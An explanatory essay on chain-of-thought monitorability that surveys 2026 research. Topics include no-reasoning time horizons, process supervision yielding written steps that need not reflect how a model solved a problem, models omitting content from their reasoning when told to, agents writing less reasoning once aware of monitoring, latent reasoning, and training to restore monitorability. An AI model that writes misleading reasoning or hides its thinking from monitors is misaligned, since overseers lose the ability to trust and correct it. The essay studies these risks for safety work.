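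*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure on a wider set of tasks. It reports that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the tasks were almost too easy to give a firm estimate. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

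Grade-school word problems are far below this limit. If Uesato and colleagues repeated their experiment with such a model, they could reward every step it wrote without knowing whether it had used any of them.

The cause seems to lie mostly in how developers build and pretrain models, before any feedback on steps or results. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) finds that models with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict ordinary text more accurately, do better without written reasoning. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence of the link and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. Since every developer wants lower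 perplexity, this trend will be hard to avoid.

Wang and colleagues also studied how well models can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the models in these tests were explicitly told to omit content, and that AISI has no figures on how often models do so unprompted. It also reports an OpenAI finding that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored.

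If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, and can also write whatever reasoning a rater wants to see, it can satisfy the rater without using the approved method. Rewarding steps that people would approve of can then produce written steps that don't reflect how the model solved the problem. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists pressure from monitors among several ways written reasoning may lose its value as evidence.

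Some researchers want models to reason in hidden states, the networks' internal numbers, instead of in text. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tried to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to do this by rewarding correct answers to word problems. The model did no better than one with no reasoning steps, because the training signal reached mainly the first of its six hidden steps. Training worked much better when the hidden steps also had to predict the written steps of a worked solution. The written steps helped during training, but the finished model doesn't produce them, so people can't inspect them when it meets an unfamiliar problem.

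Developers may be able to make written reasoning matter more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The method needs no labels, and because it uses no monitor, it doesn't teach the model to please one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things. In models without this problem, the training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

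Written reasoning can predict a model's answer without causing it, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm. A model could settle on an answer internally, then write reasoning that predicts it perfectly. To test whether the reasoning causes the answer, a developer would have to change a step and see whether the answer changes too, preferably on problems too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning.
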